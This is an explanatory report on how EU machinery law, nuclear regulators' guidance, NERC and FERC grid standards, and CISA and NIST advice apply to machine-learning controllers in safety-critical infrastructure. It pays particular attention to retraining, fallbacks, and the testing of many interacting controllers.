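Standards are often voluntary, but companies that sell machines in Europe also have to obey the law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers robots, packaging lines and other equipment with powered moving parts, but excludes machines for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety.

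The regulation treats safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" as one of six high-risk categories. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess products in these categories. If the learning system is part of a larger machine, the outside body has to assess only the learning system. The robot arm's learned system for detecting people could therefore need outside assessment, but the learned controller that plans the arm's movements would not need it under this category.

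The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning while it runs, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers train once and then freeze, which is how most owners would want to use a network.

Machines that change their own behaviour have to meet further conditions:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the ways in which the machine's behaviour is meant to develop after the sale.
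- The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- It must not change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Some of the rules resemble Bainbridge's advice from 1983. Designers must avoid jobs that require people to concentrate for long periods while monitoring a machine. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why.

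In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped most technical requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, from applying directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for the new requirements exist, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act.

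*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganisation of the obligations. A manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. But EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. This is only partly convincing, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machines would not have had to meet them sooner even without the change. The Machinery Regulation's own conditions on learning machines also still apply from January 2027. The criticism is stronger against the postponement.

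### Nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out their shared view in a non-binding paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They judge an AI system by how much harm its failure could do and how much autonomy it has. An AI program that optimises a reactor's protection ranks high on both, because people could not check each output in time.

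The regulators state that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. They also think that testing alone can't give significant assurance about most AI systems, because these systems have too many possible internal states. They therefore expect the safety of the whole plant to come mainly from its design. For example, conventional equipment could limit what the AI can do so that every output it can produce is safe. The reactor's barrier filter works the same way.

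One of their examples shows how an AI system can affect safety without performing a safety function. The system studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor may have to shut down too, so the safety systems have to act more often than their designers planned. Under TR 5469, this would be level C.

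The three regulators are open to AI in some uses. For example, if an AI-controlled robot handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box, the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping people away from the radiation.

The American regulator, the NRC, also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they could cope with AI. In October 2024 it found them generally sufficient, though some areas needed clarification. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a study by the Southwest Research Institute found possible gaps in 71 guides. Many of them assume that a person will carry out a test or an inspection. The institute expected AI in a safety system to need full testing, including tests of what happens when the software malfunctions. It also wanted such systems to detect inputs that differ greatly from their training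 data and to stop wrong outputs from spreading.

Opinion in the nuclear industry has shifted quickly. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that three years earlier people didn't mention AI and nuclear power in the same sentence. But *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a research report for the British regulator ONR, still describes the maturity of AI technology as low.

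### Several controllers, and controllers that change

IEC 61508 requires designers of redundant controllers to allow for common-cause failures, for instance with the beta-factor model. According to the IEC, the new edition adds requirements on these failures to the part on hardware. ISO 13849 uses a points system for the same purpose. Designers of a redundant safety function need at least 65 out of 100 points, which they earn for measures such as separating the wiring of the two channels or using different technologies in them.

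The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that if several reactor sites use the same AI system, one fault could affect all of them. They also see advantages in dividing a large AI system into modules with separate jobs, because engineers can trace a fault to one module and prevent it from disrupting the rest. However, this isn't evidence that modules fail less often.

None of the published standards described here provides a test for several learned controllers that react to one another. The Machinery Regulation comes closest. If a builder combines machines into a line that works as a whole, the regulation treats the line as one machine and requires the risk assessment to include the interactions between its parts, but it doesn't specify how to assess those interactions.

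In a line of ten robots, each with its own learned controller, every robot may pass its own tests and pairs of them may work well together. All ten together can still be unstable, as the examples of controllers that learn at the same time showed. The builder would have to test all ten together, with delays and faults, and no standard sets a pass mark for this.

Retraining widens the gap because if the owner retrains one of the ten controllers every month, the line has a new combination of controllers every month. According to the IEC's (2026) summary of the software part, the next edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for regression testing of safety software, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Repeating one robot's own tests could show that it still picks up parts correctly, but it wouldn't reveal that the robot now moves faster and leaves the next one with too few or too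 many parts.

The Machinery Regulation also requires keeping a record of each version of the safety software for five years after it is installed. If all ten robots used learned safety components and the owner updated each one monthly, the records would contain 600 versions after five years. Investigators could then find out which versions were running together when an accident happened, which would help them explain it, but that combination might not have been tested beforehand.

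An owner who retrains a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan may also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the change creates a hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result.

### Are the rules too rigid?

Manufacturers reasonably complain that this system works best for a product that doesn't change after its assessment, whereas a learned controller can improve with each month of data. If a manufacturer retrains a safety component monthly and an outside assessment takes three months, the manufacturer will have three newer versions by the time the assessor approves one, and customers may have to keep using a version with a known weakness.

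In the July amendment, the EU accepted complaints that delays in preparing standards for the AI Act had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the two laws could overlap for machinery. But it kept the requirement for outside assessment of self-evolving safety components.

Assessors advise manufacturers not to wait for the rules to become clearer. Intertek, which tests and certifies products, calls the amendment "a clarification, not a pause" in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. It recommends starting now on a safety case that also covers how AI updates could affect compliance. Intertek earns money from such work, but the unchanged January 2027 deadline supports its advice.

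The complaint is also weaker for ordinary control. The owner of the robot arm can retrain its controller every night if the speed limit and laser scanner stay the same, and the owner of the reactor can do so if the shutdown system stays the same. Both still have to check that the new version doesn't trigger the safety equipment more often than the old one. A slow approval process has some justification for safety functions, because even if the approved version has a known weakness, a newer one may have a weakness that nobody has found.

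## Which laws and grid rules apply to an AI controller in critical infrastructure?

A company that lets a learned controller run part of the North American grid must meet the same reliability standards as one that uses conventional software. Those standards are mandatory, but most cover the company's duties rather than its software. The most detailed documents on AI controllers are voluntary.

| Rule or document | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
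|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Companies on NERC's register, such as grid operators and power-plant owners | Duties in planning, operating and protecting the grid | Mandatory |
| NERC ride-through standard | Registered owners of plants that use inverters, such as solar farms | Staying connected through defined disturbances | Approved in July 2025, with a revision under way |
| NERC standards for data centres | Owners and operators of large data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and the grid companies that serve them | Data, studies, recording equipment and compliance with grid operators' instructions | Awaiting federal approval |
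| NERC alert on computational loads | Grid companies | A reply, though the recommended actions are voluntary | Issued in May 2026 |
| New York's order on AI | Electric, gas and water companies in the state | A list of every use of AI in their operations | Issued in September 2026, with 60 days to comply |
| Joint guidance from nine agencies | Nobody | Human oversight, fallbacks and testing for AI in operational technology | Published in December 2025 |
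| NIST profile on AI in critical infrastructure | Nobody | Practices for managing risk | Begun in April 2026 |

### How the North American standards work

NERC writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve them. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it in the United States. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject by a certain date.

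Each standard gives companies duties according to their role. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (2026), by Brinckman of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, lists several existing standards, including those that cover studies of new connections, simulation models, control-room communications and the coordination of protection settings. A company has these duties whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network makes its decisions.

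Suppose a transmission company installs a learned controller that relieves overloaded lines by switching connections in substations every five minutes. The company remains responsible for the result and can't pass its duties to the software supplier. If the regional coordinator orders the company to keep a certain line in service, the operator must be able to override the controller, and the override must still hold five minutes later, even if the controller's training would otherwise lead it to switch to a different layout.

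Transmission operators must also assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, using live data, to see whether it is within its limits and would stay there after an outage. (The regional coordinator lacked this kind of analysis during the 2003 blackout.) The learned controller could change the grid five times between assessments. The company would have to assess the grid more often or have a separate program check each switching action before it happens.

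Grid planners rely on simulation models of the equipment on the grid, and owners have to verify that these models match what they have installed. An ordinary voltage controller has a known formula and a few settings, which an engineer can enter into the model. For a neural network, the planner needs a copy of the network or an approximation of it, and either may be out of date after the network is retrained.

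The cybersecurity standards apply to the computers that run the controller. In March, FERC (2026) approved a new version of one standard, CIP-003-11. It takes account of virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several virtual ones. An owner might use virtualisation to run a learned controller and its safety monitor on the same machine. That saves money, but the owner can lose both if the machine fails or an attacker takes it over.

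### Connection rules for equipment in large numbers

Grid operators can't ask about the protection settings of a million home batteries one by one, as they can with a large power station, so they depend on rules that every device must meet before it connects. A ride-through rule, for example, might require a device to stay connected when the voltage drops to half its normal level for up to a quarter of a second. Relays usually disconnect a faulty line faster than that, so the device would still be connected when the voltage recovers.

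Without such a rule, a manufacturer might program its devices to disconnect after 0.05 seconds, and all of its devices near the fault would then disconnect together. But owners can also all use the required minimum as their setting. If they all set their devices to disconnect at exactly 0.25 seconds, a slightly longer dip disconnects every device. If they spread their settings evenly between 0.25 and 1.25 seconds, a dip of 0.35 seconds disconnects only a tenth of them.

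In July 2025, FERC approved PRC-029-1, a ride-through standard for plants that connect through inverters (New York State Reliability Council, *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary*, 2026). A revised version won 88% approval in a July 2026 vote, although the New York council voted against it. The revision passed its final ballot on 7 August (Henry, *August 2026 NERC Update*, 2026). Three days later, NERC published a guide to how leniently it would enforce the existing version.

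A learned controller can work within a connection rule if the rule takes priority. The controller could decide when a battery charges, while a fixed program that the controller cannot override decides when the battery may disconnect. Engineers could then test the fixed program once and leave it unchanged when they retrain the controller, as with the reactor's separate shutdown. If the learned controller decided when to disconnect, passing a laboratory test on a few voltage dips would not show how it would respond to others, and retraining could change its response.

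Connection rules matter more as the number of controllers grows. With them, engineers can predict how a million devices will respond to a disturbance without knowing how each device makes its other decisions. But a mistake in a rule affects every device that follows it, as happened with Germany's 50.2-hertz limit.

### The July 2026 order on data centres

Data centres draw power from the grid and have no role in running it, but they are a useful test of how quickly rules follow incidents. When the first large disconnection of data centres in Virginia happened on 10 July 2024, data centres were not on NERC's register, so they had no duties under its standards. They were still not registered when NERC (2026) circulated a draft of its alert in April 2026.

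By then NERC was already planning standards and had promised to submit the first ones by the end of the year. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit them by 31 December, and to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), cites several disturbances that data centres and cryptocurrency mines had caused or made worse, and says demand was growing too fast to rely on voluntary deadlines. Six days after FERC issued the order, about 3,800 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in Virginia.

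#### Who would have to comply

NERC first had to decide how large a site must be to require registration. In April it proposed to register sites that use at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. In August it raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. According to NERC figures cited by Brinckman, the August thresholds would cover 86% of US data-centre demand, while a 75-megawatt threshold would cover 80%. These percentages are based on about 41,800 megawatts of existing demand and another 37,700 expected by the end of 2027.

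The remaining 14% is about 11,300 megawatts, three times what disconnected in Virginia in July. NERC's definition counts the buildings at a single location as one site, so a company with eighty 45-megawatt sites in different places would have 3,600 megawatts of demand and no site on the register. If all eighty used the same protection setting, one disturbance could disconnect as much demand as the July event did. The exemption makes sense for a single 45-megawatt site, whose loss would hardly affect a large grid, but it doesn't account for what sites share, such as a protection setting.

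Texas, which has a separate grid, sets its own threshold for large customers at 75 megawatts and treats data centres and factories the same.

#### What the standards require

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the August drafts of three standards. The first requires planners to study each new data centre before it connects, and again before any "qualified change". Owners must tell planners how their sites disconnect, ride through disturbances and return to the grid, and must show that the simulation model of each site matches the installed equipment. They must update this information at least every 13 months and after any qualified change.

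An owner who retrains a site's power controller every month could install a dozen new versions between two routine updates. The draft lets each planning coordinator, the body responsible for long-term studies of an area, write its own definition of a qualified change, and that definition determines whether each new version counts. A coordinator could include any software update that affects when a site disconnects. If it included every update, it might face more studies than its staff could carry out.

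The second standard requires data centres to follow instructions from grid operators and supply the data those operators need to monitor the grid. Each site's operator must be reachable by the grid's control room, detect when that link fails, and train its staff to take spoken instructions. These rules depend on having a person at the site who can carry out an instruction, and it is reasonable to require this at sites with learned controllers too.

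The third requires recording equipment with synchronised clocks at circuit breakers and main transformers. After the next large disconnection, investigators should be able to work out which site disconnected first and what the voltage was. If a learned controller made the decision to disconnect, the electrical recordings wouldn't show why, so the owner would also need a log of the controller's inputs and outputs.

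The drafts require owners to report their ride-through settings but do not specify what those settings must be, although such a rule would deal most directly with the Virginia events. NERC left disputed technical limits for later so that it could meet the 2026 deadline with requirements adapted from existing standards.

Meier reports that a NERC working group had started work on ride-through requirements by August. The group recommended one voltage requirement for the whole country and a separate frequency requirement for each large grid, since frequency moves further on a smaller grid. The proposed standard would also cover how quickly sites resume drawing power after a fault, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning in the same second can disturb a grid as much as their loss did. The group had not yet decided how to treat cooling equipment and sites that were already running.

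#### Progress since August

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They then still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, more than a month before the deadline (Patel, 2026). In August, Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027.

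That would be more than two and a half years after the first Virginia event, with national ride-through requirements still to come. PJM's own proposal, also from November, would fill part of this gap sooner, but only on PJM's grid. The delay has some justification, because a badly chosen ride-through rule would impose the same mistake on thousands of sites. But data centres take only a year or two to build, so each year of delay adds sites whose owners may later have to change their settings.

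NERC's definition of a data centre mentions AI only as work that the computers do. The standards would apply equally to a site that trains AI models and one that mines cryptocurrency, regardless of how each controls its power supply.

### Rules that mention AI controllers

New York's order is one of the few binding measures aimed at utilities' own use of AI. It requires utilities to report what AI they use but doesn't limit what an AI system may control. A regulator could still use the reports to see that six utilities depend on the same supplier's model, which none of them could learn from its own records.

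The European Union regulates AI more directly. Its AI Act covers AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, as well as AI in products. As under the Machinery Regulation, how the rules apply depends on the controller's role, so an owner would first have to establish whether its failure could endanger people or only waste energy.

### What the agencies advise

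The most detailed official advice is the voluntary guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and its eight partners, including the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It also says that international technical standards for AI were mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

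The agencies are firmest about language models. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can make up plausible but false answers. Under this advice, an agent could draft a switching plan for an operator if something else checks the plan, but it should not decide whether a reactor needs an emergency shutdown.

For AI in general, the guidance tells owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. Taken strictly, this would discourage the arrangement at the Fadhili gas plant, where learned agents operate the process directly, though the wording does not rule it out. The agencies also suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for instance when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees with the first.

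Their advice on fallbacks is more useful for fast control, where nobody has time to approve each action. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the process switches back. For the reactor, the owner might return the cooling valve to its old PID loop if the temperature stays more than 3 degrees from its target for five minutes. The owner would have to keep the PID loop tuned and tested, even if it runs for only a few hours a year.

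The guidance also recommends that owners use contracts to require suppliers to disclose any AI built into their equipment, where the model runs and whether it needs an internet connection. The owner should be able to switch the AI features off. A supplier that learns its AI can take inappropriate actions should tell its customers, much as it would report a security flaw. Once in a contract, these requests are binding, so a large utility could impose some of the guidance on its suppliers without waiting for a law.

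The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. A learned controller that saves 1% of a plant's steam may not be worth the extra equipment, training and security it needs.

The guidance lists the risk that AI may tighten the coupling between actions and so make cascading failure more likely, which bears directly on the case for many controllers. But nearly all of its recommendations are for a single owner looking after its own systems. An owner who follows them can choose a sensible fallback threshold without knowing that 500 neighbouring sites use the same one.

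NIST has begun to write more specific advice for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a profile, which adapts its general AI risk framework to this field. The profile is meant to help operators choose practices for managing risk and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will cover predictable behaviour, safe failure, resistance to attack and the old equipment that many plants still use.

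The note gives examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy. One is a monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it. Another is a robot with a conventional fail-safe controller, which resembles the Simplex design. A third is a simulation that helps manage data centres at several sites during an emergency without overloading the local grid. This comes closest to the problem of many controllers, but the note doesn't explain how to test such a system.

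NIST asked companies and researchers to point out gaps in the existing guidance. The combined behaviour of separately owned controllers would be a good candidate.

### Who has to check how the controllers behave together?

On the North American grid, the duty falls mostly on planners and grid operators, who must study the grid as a whole. But they can study only the controllers they know about, using the models that owners give them.

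Suppose thirty 100-megawatt data centres connect to the same part of the grid over three years. The planner studies each one and correctly finds that the grid can withstand its loss. A short circuit would disconnect all thirty at once, a loss of 3,000 megawatts, but the simulation will show this only if it includes the right protection settings for the earlier sites. If it treats those sites as ordinary demand that stays connected, each study will show only the loss of the new site, which the grid can withstand.

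NERC's working group has noticed this gap. Meier describes a plan for a standard that would require planners and operators to study what happens when whole clusters of data centres disconnect and reconnect. A second standard would require owners to report unexpected disconnections, find the causes and check their models against what happened. In August it was uncertain whether work on either standard would start, because NERC was about to replace the committee that authorises such projects.

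Even these standards would cover only data centres, but learned controllers may also run batteries, heat pumps, vehicle chargers and solar inverters. Most of these devices are far too small to register individually. If a supplier sends the same faulty update to a million 5-kilowatt batteries, it can shift 5,000 megawatts of demand. Each owner is responsible for one battery and the grid company for a reliable electricity supply, but only the supplier knows that a million devices have just changed their behaviour.

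In a factory, this duty falls on the company that assembles the production line. A grid has no such company; thousands of owners add parts over decades, and no single party can require that the parts be tested together before they are switched on.

The planner is probably best placed to do this job because it already has a model of the whole area and a duty to keep it accurate. It would need three things that the August drafts don't clearly provide: the software version at each site, notice before a supplier updates many sites, and the power to make the supplier update them in stages. If a supplier updated 1% of its batteries first, a fault that affected every updated battery would move 50 megawatts instead of 5,000. The planner could then compare the grid's response with its simulation before the supplier updated the rest.
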